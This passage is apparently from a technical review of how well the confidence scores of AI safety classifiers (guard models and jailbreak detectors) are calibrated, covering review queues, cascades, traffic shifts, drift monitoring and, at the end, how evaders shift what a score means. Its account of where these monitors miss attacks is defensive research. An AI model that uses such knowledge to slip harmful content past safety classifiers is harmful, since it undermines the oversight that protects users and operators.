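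Whether temperature scaling is enough also depends on the unit being labelled. *Evaluation protocols for historical script classification* (2026) compared hard labels, experts' soft labels and temperature scaling for identifying the style of old handwriting. Temperature scaling gave better calibration than soft labels on small patches of a page. On whole pages, it turned overconfidence into underconfidence, with an average confidence of 0.436 and an accuracy of 0.541. Soft labels gave an ECE of 0.052 to 0.112 on pages, compared with 0.163 for the hard-label model without scaling. A similar mistake with a guard would be to fit a temperature on single messages and then combine the scores into a verdict on a whole conversation.

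### Comparisons on guard models

Two studies of actual guards compare temperature scaling with additional training, though neither uses annotators' votes. In *Guarding the Meaning*, Pinneri and Louizos tested temperature scaling, their own method, and the two together. Their method trains a guard to give all paraphrases of a reply the same pooled score. The table gives the ECE on BeaverTails. These figures come from a separate set of results and differ slightly from those in the previous section.

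| Guard | Original | Temperature only | Paraphrase training only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 0.287 | 0.181 | 0.186 | 0.120 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 0.256 | 0.174 | 0.182 | 0.118 |
| Granite Guardian 2B | 0.047 | 0.056 | 0.090 | 0.073 |
| Granite Guardian 8B | 0.087 | 0.087 | 0.130 | 0.045 |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 0.484 | 0.322 | 0.428 | 0.220 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 0.484 | 0.385 | 0.444 | 0.237 |
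| Average | 0.274 | 0.201 | 0.243 | 0.135 |

Temperature scaling alone reduced the average error by 27%, paraphrase training alone reduced it by 11%, and the two together halved it. Training and scaling can evidently complement each other, unlike smoothing and scaling in the cyberbullying experiment. One likely reason is that the paraphrase training also changed some verdicts, and accuracy rose for all six guards.

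The fitted temperatures support the previous section's explanation of why the training made the Granite guards worse. Their best temperatures were 1.13 and 0.96 before training, already close to 1, and 0.75 and 0.57 afterwards. A temperature below 1 sharpens a guard's scores, so the lower values mean that training had made these guards underconfident. Even after both training and scaling, the smaller guard was worse calibrated than at the start.

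ShieldGemma shows that ECE can improve without making a model's confidence more useful. Only 48% of the 9B model's verdicts matched the benchmark's labels, and its fitted temperature reached 5, the highest value allowed. Without that limit, temperature scaling could lower its ECE to about 0.02 by moving every score to 0.5. The verdicts would be as unreliable as before, and the operator couldn't use the model's confidence to decide which ones to trust.

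In *UniGuard*, Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) tested calibration methods on unfamiliar kinds of input. They fine-tuned the smallest Qwen3Guard on prompts, replies, conversations and invented records of AI agents at work, then tested it on three outside benchmarks. One contains agent records in a different format, and the other two require judging whether something breaks a policy supplied with the case. Without calibration, the average ECE was 0.300. A temperature fitted on held-out training material lowered it to 0.185, contextual calibration to 0.153, and Thermometer, a method that trains a small second model to choose the temperature, to about 0.102. A penalty on miscalibration during training lowered the average to 0.079.

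Temperature scaling removed well over a third of the error but came last among the four methods. The comparison may not be perfectly controlled, because the figures may come from separate training runs. A temperature can't change F1 at a threshold of 0.5, yet F1 on one benchmark was 66.8% for the uncalibrated guard and 64.7% for the one with a temperature. That 2.1-point difference could hardly explain the gap in ECE between 0.185 and 0.079. On these unfamiliar inputs, the best calibration came from training with a penalty on the guard's confidence rather than with softened labels.

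## Can the confidence score decide which cases go to a reviewer?

An operator can use a guard's confidence to find many of its mistakes for review. This depends on how the scores rank the cases, not on their exact values (see the first section). Calibration matters when the operator weighs the consequences of mistakes, keeps a fixed cutoff or compares scores from several guards. Even with calibrated scores, reviewers don't see the mistakes that the guard makes with high confidence.

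### What each use of the score requires

| Use | What the scores must get right | Does temperature scaling change the result? |
|---|---|---|
| Block the highest-scoring 1% of messages | Unsafe messages rank above safe ones | No |
| Review the 500 least certain verdicts of the day | Wrong verdicts rank below correct ones in confidence | No |
| Weigh a miss against a false alarm | True probabilities near the threshold | Yes |
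| Estimate how much harm got through | True probabilities on average | Yes |
| Fill one review queue from several guards | The same score means the same risk for every guard | Yes |

If a calibrated guard lets through 95,000 messages with an average unsafe score of 0.004, about 380 of them are harmful. An overconfident guard might rank the same messages in the same order but give them an average score of 0.001, so the operator would expect only 95 harmful ones.

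The first section gave the threshold for choosing between allowing and blocking a message. Sending it to a reviewer is a third option. Suppose allowing an unsafe message costs $20, blocking a safe one costs $5, a review costs $1, and the reviewer is always right. If the probability that a message is unsafe is *p*, allowing it costs 20*p* dollars on average and blocking it costs 5(1 − *p*).

| Probability of "unsafe" | Allow | Block | Review | Cheapest |
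|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | $0.40 | $4.90 | $1.00 | Allow |
| 0.10 | $2.00 | $4.50 | $1.00 | Review |
| 0.50 | $10.00 | $2.50 | $1.00 | Review |
| 0.90 | $18.00 | $0.50 | $1.00 | Block |

Without a reviewer, the operator should block every message that scores above 0.20. If a reviewer is available, review is the cheapest option for scores between 0.05 and 0.80. An overconfident guard that scores the second message at 0.02 would let it through, at an expected cost of $2 instead of $1. A "safe" verdict needs a confidence of 0.95 to skip review, but an "unsafe" verdict needs only 0.80. A single confidence cutoff for both verdicts is right only if a miss and a wrongful block cost the same.

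### Cascades

A cascade runs a low-compute guard on every message and passes only the uncertain cases to a stronger model or a person. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes two open guards that can work this way. The 4-billion-parameter guard can judge cases that the 0.8-billion-parameter guard scores as uncertain, and people review those that remain unclear.

*Calibrated Deferral Routing for Cost-Efficient Guardrails*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, tested 18 guards from four families on ten benchmarks. Their ECE ranged from 6% to 28%, and temperature scaling, Platt scaling or isotonic regression brought it below 2.5% in most cases. A cascade from a 2-billion- to an 8-billion-parameter guard came within one percentage point of the larger guard's accuracy and cut inference cost by 55%. If cost is proportional to size, running the small guard on every case accounts for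 25 of the remaining 45 percentage points, so the cascade must have passed about a fifth of the cases to the larger guard.

The low calibration errors probably required calibration data similar to the test data, since Liu and colleagues found that temperatures fitted on one dataset hardly helped guards on other datasets. The savings may depend less on calibration than the title suggests, because an operator who chose the cutoff on labelled data could get exactly the same cascade without temperature scaling.

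### When recalibration changes which cases the guard defers

Temperature scaling changes how many of a guard's verdicts fall below a fixed confidence cutoff, without changing their order. *SafeRoute* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2025) paired the 1-billion- and 8-billion-parameter versions of Llama Guard 3. One of its rules called the larger guard whenever the smaller one's confidence was below about 0.89. A call counted as useful only if the smaller guard was wrong and the larger one right. The F1 of these routing decisions averaged 0.35 over six datasets and fell to 0.17 after temperature scaling, most likely because scaling pushed many more cases below the unchanged cutoff. Since the order of the cases stayed the same, choosing a new cutoff would have restored the original result.

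Platt scaling can change the order in which cases reach a reviewer, because it also shifts the scores. Suppose one message has an unsafe score of 0.90 and another has a score of 0.05. The first verdict is less confident, so a reviewer would see it first. Adding 1.5 to both logit differences raises the scores to 0.98 and 0.19, which makes the "safe" verdict the less confident one. This could help a guard whose errors are mostly "safe" verdicts, as the original Llama Guard's were on WildGuardMix.

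Confidence scores need to be calibrated if they are used to compare cases from different guards. Suppose a prompt guard has a confidence of 0.95 but is right 80% of the time, while a reply guard has a confidence of 0.85 and is right 85% of the time. A shared queue of the least confident verdicts would fill up with the reply guard's cases, even though the prompt guard is wrong more often.

Calibration also lets an operator keep the same cutoff when replacing a guard. *Calibration-Aware Uncertainty Cascades for Efficient Heterogeneous Model Collaboration* (2026) shows that a calibrated small model should decide a case itself if its confidence is at least

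$$\tau^\star = 1 - (r + \lambda c)$$

where *r* is the large model's error rate, *c* the cost of calling it and λ the weight on that cost. If the large model is wrong 8% of the time and a call is worth two percentage points of error, the cutoff is 0.90 for any calibrated small model. With a miscalibrated one, the extra loss is at most the average gap between its confidence and its accuracy.

Pham and colleagues tested a fixed confidence cutoff on a guard. They tuned it on held-out training data so that the guard would decide at least 80% of cases itself and send the rest to reviewers. On three outside benchmarks, the version trained with a penalty on miscalibration decided about three quarters of the cases, while the version trained without it decided only about two fifths. The version without the penalty would therefore have sent more than twice as many cases to reviewers.

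### Which score finds the mistakes?

Hu compared two kinds of confidence in six general language models asked to flag harmful content: the probability of the answer token, and a rating from 1 to 10 that the model wrote out. The table also gives AURC, the average error rate along the risk-coverage curve (lower is better). The last column, calculated from Hu's error rates, shows the percentage of each model's mistakes that were in the half of its verdicts with the lowest token probabilities. Random selection would put 50% there.

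| Model | ECE, token | ECE, stated | AURC, token | AURC, stated | Mistakes in least certain half |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.126 | 0.088 | 0.048 | 0.067 | 84% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.168 | 0.105 | 0.082 | 0.097 | 76% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.195 | 0.086 | 0.096 | 0.102 | 80% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.197 | 0.166 | 0.137 | 0.152 | 76% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.127 | 0.040 | 0.246 | 0.305 | 62% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.368 | 0.189 | 0.300 | 0.329 | 64% |

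Stated confidence was better calibrated for every model, but token probabilities were better at ranking mistakes. This may be partly because stated confidence uses a ten-point scale, which gives many verdicts the same score. An operator who chose a model by ECE might pick OLMo 2, but reviewing half of its verdicts would catch only 62% of its mistakes. A third signal, how often five sampled answers agreed, ranked mistakes worse than token probabilities for every model.

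The dedicated guards show the same mismatch. Aegis had the lowest ECE of the four that Hu tested, but WildGuard had a better AURC, 0.069 against 0.083. ShieldGemma 9B was better calibrated than the average general model but had a worse AURC, 0.174 against 0.140. AURC also rises with the number of mistakes, so ShieldGemma's many misses explain part of its worse score.

An operator can also train a separate model to predict mistakes. In *LLM Performance Predictors*, Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026) had general-purpose models moderate 1,680 texts and 1,500 short videos, then trained a linear model to predict whether each verdict was right. Its inputs included token probabilities, stated confidence and whether the moderating model had labelled the evidence or the policy inconclusive.

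In their setting, a review counts as 0.64 of a mistake, so it is worthwhile only if the verdict has more than a 64% chance of being wrong. The numbers below are rough estimates based on the reported scores for GPT-4o-mini on the texts. The last column applies the 0.64 weight to each review.

| Rule for sending cases to review | Reviews | Mistakes caught | Mistakes left | Total cost, in mistakes |
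|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 150 | 150 |
| Token confidence | 339 | 119 | 31 | 248 |
| Learned prediction | 148 | 105 | 45 | 140 |

Choosing cases for review by token confidence costs more than reviewing none, because only about a third of the reviews catch a mistake. The learned prediction is much more selective, but it saves only about 7%. Bachar and colleagues report a far larger saving, from $127 without review to $38, but their formula counts the benefit of each caught mistake twice. It leaves out the cost of that mistake and then also subtracts it from the total. If a review cost a tenth as much as a mistake, the total would be about 65 with token confidence and 60 with the learned prediction, both far lower than without review. On the videos, the learned prediction helped with some models, but for others it ranked mistakes less well than token confidence did.

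### Whether the reviewer would do better

Confidence measures how likely the first guard is to be wrong, but a second opinion helps only if it is more likely to be right. *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* (Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) proves that the best rule defers a case when the second model's chance of being right exceeds the first's by more than a margin set by the cost of the call. For example, a guard might be 60% likely to be right about both a coded request and an ambiguous joke. If a stronger model is 95% likely to be right about the request but still 60% about the joke, only the request is worth sending. Confidence alone is enough when the second model is equally reliable on every case. It can fail when the second model is a specialist, when labels are noisy or when traffic changes.

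*SafeRoute* measures how much a small safety classifier could gain by passing selected cases to a larger one. An oracle that called the larger Llama Guard only where it would correct the smaller one would call it for 5% of the WildGuardMix test cases and reach an F1 of 0.81, compared with 0.67 for the small model alone and 0.71 for the large one. Lee and colleagues trained a router on the small model's internal features to predict these cases. Its routing F1 averaged 0.50, against 0.35 for the plain confidence rule, though the plain rule did better on OpenAI's moderation dataset.

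*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) points out that most research on deferral assumes an expert whose performance never changes, whereas reviewers get tired and can handle only so many cases. In the cost example above, review had the lowest cost for scores between 0.05 and 0.80. If tired reviewers get 20% of cases wrong, that range shrinks to between about 0.12 and 0.38. Sending more cases to the same reviewers can therefore make some reviews not worth doing.

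### Contested cases

Low confidence is a poor way to find the cases on which people disagree, which an operator may want to send to a reviewer. In the cyberbullying experiment in *Calibrate, Don't Retrain*, the correlation between the classifier's uncertainty and disagreement among five annotators was only 0.12, even for the version trained on votes. Using uncertainty to detect contested comments gave an AUROC of 0.54, barely above chance, and recalibration did not help.

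Confidence was still useful for finding mistakes. When the classifier sent its least confident 30% of comments to a reviewer, it classified 77.0% of the rest correctly. Bisharat and colleagues also tried sending the comments that annotators disagreed about most, which an operator would not know in advance, and accuracy on the rest was 75.0%. Combining the two rankings gave 77.2%, which is not a meaningful improvement over confidence alone. Contested comments had nearly twice the error rate of clear ones, but they made up about three quarters of the dataset, so knowing that a comment was contested did little to help find the mistakes.

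The weak correlation may not hold for every classifier. Five votes give a noisy measure of disagreement. Kohli's classifier, trained on 58 safety ratings per conversation, reached a correlation of 0.77. With that many ratings, an operator could perhaps keep a separate queue for cases people are likely to disagree about.

One reviewer may not settle a contested case. A single annotator's labels matched the majority of the other four with an F1 of 0.53, while the best classifiers reached about 0.70 against the majority of all five. These scores are not strictly comparable because they use different majorities, and the annotators were crowd workers rather than professional moderators. But if reasonable people split three to two on a comment, sending it to one reviewer mostly adds another vote. Bisharat and colleagues recommend choosing cases by confidence and showing reviewers the predicted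 split. They did not test whether this improves reviewers' decisions, and seeing the split could bias them.

### Mistakes that no one reviews

Suppose a perfectly calibrated guard decides 90,000 messages by itself, each with a confidence of 0.99. About 900 of those verdicts are wrong, and a better reviewer or a stronger second model would not correct any of them, because they are never sent for review.

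ECE does not measure this risk well, so Lek and colleagues also counted how often each guard was wrong with confidence above 90%. Qwen3Guard, which ranks unsafe content very well, made substantially more of these mistakes than LLaDA-Guard. Label smoothing can make this worse by moving wrong verdicts into the most confident group.

Predicting how much a second opinion would help can recover some of these cases. *Calibrate-Then-Delegate* (Pona, Kazemi and colleagues, 2026) used a small classifier that reads a language model's internal state to detect high-stakes conversations, a task related to, but different from, a guard's. In one conversation, a user asked how to damage someone's car and the chatbot explained how to puncture a tyre. The classifier rated it low-stakes with high confidence. The conversation ranked 100th out of 128 by uncertainty, far too low for review when the budget covered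 20% of cases. A second classifier, trained to predict how much review by a stronger model would improve the score, selected it. When the budget covered 35% of cases, choosing cases this way raised accuracy by 2.8 percentage points over choosing by uncertainty, though this method can still miss errors.

Reviewers see only the cases the system sends them, so their decisions won't reveal mistakes among the confident verdicts it doesn't send. To find those, an operator has to check a random sample of confident verdicts. If 1% of them are wrong, a sample of 1,000 should contain about ten mistakes, but if only one in 10,000 is wrong, a sample of that size will contain none about 90% of the time.

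## Does calibration survive a change in traffic?

Calibration usually does not survive a change in traffic. A guard is calibrated for a particular mix of messages, and the mix changes when harm becomes rarer, when the operator switches to another chatbot, or when users start to phrase things differently. If only the share of unsafe messages has changed, a short formula restores calibration. After most other changes, the operator needs new labels. Some training methods reduce the loss of calibration, but most of the evidence for them comes from image classifiers.

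### When harm is rarer than in the test data

Benchmarks contain a far higher share of harmful prompts than many operators see. In the audit by Liu and colleagues, 44% of the WildGuardMix prompts are unsafe, compared with 13% of the ToxicChat prompts, which came from a public chatbot demo. In a homework app, the share might be one in a thousand.

Let π be the prevalence in the data on which the guard is calibrated, and π′ the prevalence in the new traffic. Bayes' rule is simplest in terms of odds. For a message with score *s*,

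$$\frac{s}{1-s} = L \times \frac{\pi}{1-\pi}$$

where *L* is how many times more common that score is among unsafe messages than among safe ones. If *L* stays the same, only the last factor changes, and the corrected probability *s*′ follows from

$$\frac{s'}{1-s'} = \frac{s}{1-s} \times \frac{\pi'/(1-\pi')}{\pi/(1-\pi)}$$

Suppose the guard is calibrated on data that is half unsafe, and it scores a message at 0.90. The odds that the message is unsafe are 9 to 1. When only one message in a thousand is unsafe, those odds fall to 9 to 999, a probability of 0.9%. For example, suppose 9% of unsafe messages and 1% of safe ones get this score. Of a million messages, 1,000 would be unsafe, and 90 unsafe messages and 9,990 safe ones would score 0.90.

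| Score calibrated at 50% unsafe | 10% unsafe | 1% unsafe | 0.1% unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 10% | 1.0% | 0.1% |
| 0.90 | 50% | 8.3% | 0.9% |
| 0.99 | 92% | 50% | 9.0% |
| 0.999 | 99% | 91% | 50% |

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* gives the same correction as a shift in log-odds. For the last column, the correction subtracts 6.9 from the difference between each message's two logits. This is Platt scaling with the slope fixed at 1. Temperature scaling can't make this correction because it only rescales the logits and can't shift them by a constant. The correction keeps the messages in the same order, so AUROC does not change, but thresholds change a lot. The homework helper that blocks everything with more than a 10% chance of being unsafe would need a threshold of 0.991 on the original scores.

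For most guards π is hard to determine, because developers rarely say how much of the training data was unsafe. LLaDA-Guard is an exception because Lek and colleagues trained it on equal numbers of safe and unsafe examples, and their formula for the probability explicitly assumes that the two are equally common. If the operator has since fitted a temperature or a Platt correction, the prevalence in the fitting data is a better choice for π.

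The formula works only if safe and unsafe messages each look the same as they did in the benchmark. Benchmarks often break this assumption by including harmless prompts that resemble dangerous ones. If one message in a thousand is unsafe, and ordinary safe messages score about 0.90 only a tenth as often as the benchmark's safe messages do, the formula gives a probability of 0.9% when it should be 8.3%. The original scores also have to be accurate near 1. A guard that outputs 0.999 where 0.99 would be right has a negligible calibration error on the benchmark, but at the same rate of unsafe messages, its corrected probability is 50% when it should be 9%.

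The new prevalence is hard to estimate when harm is rare. If 0.1% of messages are unsafe, a random sample of 10,000 would contain about ten unsafe ones, give or take three. The operator could instead work backwards from the share of messages that the guard flags. This needs no new labels, but it is sensitive to small errors in the assumed false positive rate. Suppose the guard catches 90% of unsafe messages, and the operator believes it flags 2% of safe messages when it really flags 2.5%. The estimated prevalence would then be 0.67%, almost seven times the true value.

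Soft labels do not remove the need for the correction, because a guard trained with label smoothing still learns how common harm was in its training data. The operator also has to undo the smoothing before correcting the odds. With ε = 0.1, the ideal score never exceeds 0.95. If the operator put 0.95 straight into the formula at a prevalence of one in a thousand, even the most blatant threat would get a harm probability of only 1.9%.

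Annotators' votes make the correction harder. If 60% of people object to a certain joke, 60% will still object when harmful messages become rarer, so a score of 0.6 should stay at 0.6, but the formula would lower it to 0.0015. A guard might also output 0.6 for a coded message because 60% of such messages in its training data were bomb requests, which everyone objects to, and the rest were riddles, which nobody minds. That score does depend on the mix of bomb requests and riddles in the traffic. The operator can't tell from the score alone which case applies, so they would need votes on a sample of the new traffic.

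### Harmless messages from real users

False-alarm rates can rise substantially when a classifier moves from curated prompts to real ones. *Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) measured this for jailbreak detectors that mostly use a chatbot's internal signals. These are not guard models, but their operators have to set thresholds in the same way. The researchers set each threshold on 200 prompts from Dolly, a curated set of ordinary instructions, so that the detector would flag 5% of harmless prompts. They then ran the detectors on harmless prompts from real users. The table shows the percentage of harmless ToxicChat prompts flagged, by detector and by the chatbot it was protecting.

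| Detector | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Mistral | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTK (compares the prompt with stored examples) | 23.6% | 11.6% | 27.2% | 25.2% |
| Linear probe on the internal state | 19.8% | 12.4% | 16.6% | 16.4% |
| GradSafe (compares gradients) | 7.8% | 11.0% | 30.4% | 26.0% |
| HiddenDetect (looks for signs of refusal) | 7.8% | 6.8% | 2.6% | 9.8% |
| Perplexity (how unusual the text is) | 16.2% | 12.2% | 13.8% | 17.4% |

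Only one of the 20 combinations stayed within the 5% limit. With 200 prompts, chance could push the false-alarm rate up to about 9%, but 16 combinations exceeded that. On WildChat, another collection of real conversations, 19 of the 20 were over the limit. MTK had fewer false alarms when its threshold came from an equally small sample of ToxicChat, so the small calibration set does not explain the gap. MTK and the probe had also used other Dolly prompts as examples of harmless text, and Dolly prompts scored lower than real ones. A guard developer who sets a threshold on held-out training data could run into the same problem.

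If one message in a thousand were unsafe, such a rise would produce many more false alarms for each unsafe message caught. If a detector caught every unsafe message and kept to its 5% false-positive limit, one flagged message in 51 would be unsafe. At MTK's false-positive rate for Vicuna, it would be one in 253.

Thresholds set on ToxicChat brought false alarms back to roughly 5%, but the linear probe's average detection rate across twelve kinds of jailbreak fell from 95.4% to 70.5% on Llama 2, and from 76.5% to 40.3% on Vicuna. Much of the detection under the curated threshold had therefore depended on more false alarms than the operator had agreed to. With false alarms limited to 1%, none of the detectors that read internal signals caught more than 42% of jailbreaks on average, although the best of them had an AUROC of 0.96.

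Text classifiers have similar trouble with some kinds of harmless writing. In *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, Leong (2026) fine-tuned a small DeBERTa model on WildGuardMix and tested it on a mixture of supposedly benign prompts. The model flagged 62% of those that asked for creative writing. Some of the flagged prompts may have been harmful, but the operator of a fiction app should not trust a threshold chosen in another setting.

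### A new chatbot behind the guard

When a guard labels replies, its calibration also depends on which chatbot wrote them. Liu and colleagues took replies to jailbreak attempts from the HarmBench project and grouped them by the model that produced them. The table shows each guard's lowest, highest and average ECE across ten such models.

| Guard | Lowest ECE | Highest ECE | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
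| Llama Guard | 0.105 (Llama 2) | 0.494 (Solar) | 0.317 |
| Llama Guard 2 | 0.058 (Qwen) | 0.394 (Zephyr) | 0.248 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.171 (Qwen) | 0.365 (Koala) | 0.278 |
| Aegis Defensive | 0.222 (Solar) | 0.408 (Llama 2) | 0.314 |
| Aegis Permissive | 0.174 (Qwen) | 0.363 (Starling) | 0.276 |
| WildGuard | 0.092 (Qwen) | 0.373 (Koala) | 0.198 |
| HarmBench (Llama) | 0.064 (Qwen) | 0.267 (Koala) | 0.201 |
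| HarmBench (Mistral) | 0.030 (Qwen) | 0.301 (Solar) | 0.186 |
| MD-Judge | 0.144 (Qwen) | 0.262 (Koala) | 0.212 |

These figures somewhat exaggerate the problem. Each group's 33 to 69 replies are split among as many as 15 bins, so even a perfectly calibrated guard would show a sizeable error. Over all replies, WildGuard's ECE was 0.131, well below its average of 0.198 across the separate groups. Part of that difference is noise, and part comes from opposite errors cancelling in the larger set. Still, WildGuard's gap of 28 percentage points between Qwen and Koala is probably too large to be chance. Attacks also succeed more often against some chatbots than others, so some of the spread probably comes from differences in the prevalence of harmful replies.

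Liu and colleagues suggest that guards do better on unfamiliar chatbots if they were trained on replies from many models, as WildGuard and the HarmBench classifiers were. The averages support this, although the HarmBench classifiers had the advantage of data from their own project. But varied training did not make calibration more even across chatbots. WildGuard's ECE varied more than that of either Aegis guard, though both Aegis guards were trained only on replies from Mistral.

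Some safety classifiers read a language model's internal state instead of its text, so any update to that model changes their input. Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) simulated such updates in *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust* by adding noise to the internal features that a toxicity classifier reads. Accuracy fell to 51.7%, about chance, but average confidence fell only from 0.85 to 0.73, so an operator monitoring confidence alone could have missed the failure.

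Random noise, as the paper defines it, would rotate the feature vector by about 31 degrees, far more than the roughly one degree the paper describes. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 in each of 896 dimensions has a total length of about 0.6, while the feature vector has a length of 1. The result would be alarming if the rotation were only one degree. Sahoo and colleagues did not test a real model update, and their result mainly shows that confidence can stay high after a classifier has stopped working.

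### New jailbreaks, languages and rules

The best evidence on drift over time concerns jailbreaks. In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) assembled 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless queries dated from February to December 2023. A detector trained on the first month's data missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later. An operator still relying on the early figure would then underestimate the miss rate by a factor of more than 27.

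Retraining every week on the detector's own verdicts, without any new human labels, cut the miss rate from 4% to 0.3% while flagging 0.1% of harmless queries. It worked as well as weekly retraining on human labels. This depends on attacks changing gradually, since a detector can't correctly label an attack it doesn't recognise at all. The study measured errors but not calibration, which self-training might well harm. If the detector scores a certain kind of message at 0.7 and is then trained to label all such messages "jailbreak", it learns to score them near 1. Using the 0.7 itself as a soft label would avoid this but also preserve any error in the score.

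There is less evidence on changes in language. The multilingual tests of label smoothing described earlier used general language models and exam questions. Leong included harmful prompts in Singlish, an English-based creole spoken in Singapore, but measured how quickly a monitor detected the change in scores, not how well the classifiers were calibrated.

A change of rules is different because the messages stay the same and only the correct labels change. If an operator decides that a chatbot may now discuss drug doses, the guard will keep giving those replies the same high scores, and analysing unlabelled traffic cannot reveal that the scores are now wrong. In *Available Guardrails*, Priye, Wang and colleagues (2026) simulated shifts of this kind in a system that sorts users' requests by purpose and accepts only its confident decisions. After a shift of 5%, fresh labels brought the precision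 of accepted decisions back to 91%, but the system then accepted only about half as many, and after a shift of 10% it accepted none.

### Does any calibration method last?

Temperature scaling is fragile when the data shifts. In 2019 Yaniv Ovadia and colleagues found that it worked well on images like those used to fit the temperature but lost much of its benefit as the images became more distorted. Ensembles, which average the predictions of several models, held up better. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) found much the same with satellite images, though ensembles helped only partly. Under heavy cloud, applying a temperature fitted on clear images barely changed one model's ECE, which went from 0.400 to 0.403.

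The broadest recent comparison, *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues, 2025), includes label smoothing. The researchers trained 420 image classifiers on eight tasks and tested them on real changes, such as a new hospital scanner or a different part of the world. Without any correction after training, combining label smoothing with a second penalty on confident predictions gave the best calibration under shift. When the researchers also fitted a correction after training, the special training was no longer needed. Ensembles improved calibration with and without shift, especially if each member was calibrated before averaging. Models fine-tuned from large pretrained ones were consistently better calibrated than those trained from scratch, which is mildly encouraging for safety classifiers.

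For a single classifier, the most effective step was to add a few images unrelated to the task, such as close-ups of textures, to the data used for the correction. This probably works by lowering confidence overall, which would explain why better calibration under shift often came with worse calibration on familiar images. It may not work for guards, because text unrelated to harm still belongs to one of their classes. A guard should be confident that a soup recipe is safe, whereas a chest X-ray classifier should have low confidence on a photograph of tree bark, which fits none of its classes.

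Confidence may also stop identifying mistakes under shift, even if average calibration improves. When Xia and colleagues tested smoothed classifiers on unfamiliar sketches, many more of the classifiers' most confident predictions were wrong. Peterson and colleagues reported that training on annotators' votes improved robustness, but again only for photographs.

None of the studies discussed here trains the same guard on hard and soft labels and tests both versions under shift. Pham and colleagues come closest by comparing a fitted temperature with a penalty on miscalibration during training, but that penalty is not a soft label. Training a separate model to judge the guard does not solve the problem either. *CorrectGuard* (2026) trained models to predict whether a guardrail's verdict is right and tested them on 13 datasets left out of training. The best combination still had an average ECE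 of 0.206.

Recalibrating on unlabelled traffic would be the easiest remedy, but it has mostly failed on guards. Liu and colleagues tested batch calibration, which assumes that safe and unsafe messages are about equally common, on six guards. It raised every guard's average ECE on prompts, and the overall average rose from 0.211 to 0.257. On replies from ten chatbots, the average was almost unchanged, at 0.253 compared with 0.248 before.

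Leong tried a more careful approach based on conformal prediction, a method that returns a set of labels meant to include the correct one 90% of the time. If the set contains both labels or neither, the case goes to a reviewer. After a shift, the method gives more weight to old labelled examples that resemble the new traffic. To estimate this resemblance, Leong trained a simple model to tell old messages from new ones using each classifier's internal features. For three of the four classifiers, including Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma, this model separated old from new so completely that every old example got the same minimum weight, and the reweighting had almost no effect.

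Compressing the features to 32 dimensions appeared to fix this. On a sample of jailbreaks, the share of Llama Guard 3's label sets that included the correct label rose from 55.5% to 88.5%. But a method that always returned both labels would score 100% and send every message to a reviewer, and Leong did not record how many of the sets contained both.

### Monitoring and refitting

An operator can watch for shifts by comparing recent scores with a stored reference sample. Leong's monitor takes the last 100 or 200 scores and raises an alarm when their distribution differs too much from the reference. In 87% of 800 trials, it raised an alarm only after the change and raised none on an unchanged stream. With the shorter window, it took about 40 messages on average to detect the change. It was slowest with Llama Guard 3 on the Singlish prompts, at 94 messages.

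These trials were easy, however, because the stream switched abruptly from harmless prompts to mostly harmful ones. In a simulation with a partial change, the monitor caught four cases in five only when at least 20% of the traffic changed. A method that accumulates small deviations over time caught a change of 4%, but only after about 930 messages. A rise in harmful prompts from 0.1% to 1% of traffic is smaller than any change in that simulation, yet it would make the corrected probabilities wrong by a factor of up to ten.

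A varied mix of harmless text can also set off the alarm. When Leong combined several kinds, including code and fiction, the false-alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. Resetting the alarm threshold on the mixed traffic lowered the rate to 2.6%. The reference sample therefore has to come from the operator's own traffic. An alarm shows only that the scores have changed, so someone has to label recent messages to find out whether the guard has become less accurate.

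If the labels show that only prevalence has changed, the operator can adjust the scores with the odds formula or reweight the old calibration data. Either method can restore reliability, but the system may then accept few cases. In one test by Priye and colleagues, requests outside the system's scope rose to 30% of traffic, and the precision of accepted decisions fell to 75%. Reweighting with that exact share raised precision to 93.5%, but the system then accepted only 45.5% of cases. For any other shift, the operator has to refit the correction on new labels, and retrain the guard if it now ranks messages badly.

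The number of labels this takes depends on what the operator wants to guarantee. Priye and colleagues calculate how many are needed for an 80% chance of certifying that at least 90% of accepted decisions are correct. If 95% are actually correct, a single overall guarantee needs 179 labelled decisions. Separate guarantees for 50 groups, which could be languages or types of harm, need 450 each, or 22,500 in all. If only 91% are correct, each of the 50 groups needs 13,407.

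## What is confidence worth against someone trying to evade the classifier?

An operator can't rely on a guard's confidence when the sender has learned how the guard scores messages. Calibration describes traffic on average, and an evader looks for the exceptions. In one audit, six guards had more than twice as much calibration error on jailbreak prompts as on ordinary ones. Detectors for a related kind of attack scored the attacks they missed close to zero. Temperature scaling can't single out such misses. Training on softened labels has made some text classifiers harder to fool, but part of that protection may not be real.

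### An evader can change what a score means

Suppose a classifier gives 10,000 messages a day a score of 0.02, and 200 of them (2%) are unsafe, so the score is calibrated. Then one user finds unsafe messages that also score 0.02 and sends 1,000 of them in a day. Now 1,200 of the 11,000 messages with that score are unsafe, or about 11%, although the classifier has not changed.

The operator could recalibrate and raise the score to 0.11, but the new score would be accurate only if the user sent just as many of these messages the next day. If the user stopped, the new score would be too high for everyone else. If the user switched to messages that originally scored 0.01, the operator would have corrected the wrong score.

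In the definition of calibration, the probability depends on the mix of messages, *D*:

$$P_D(\text{unsafe} \mid \text{score} = s) = s$$

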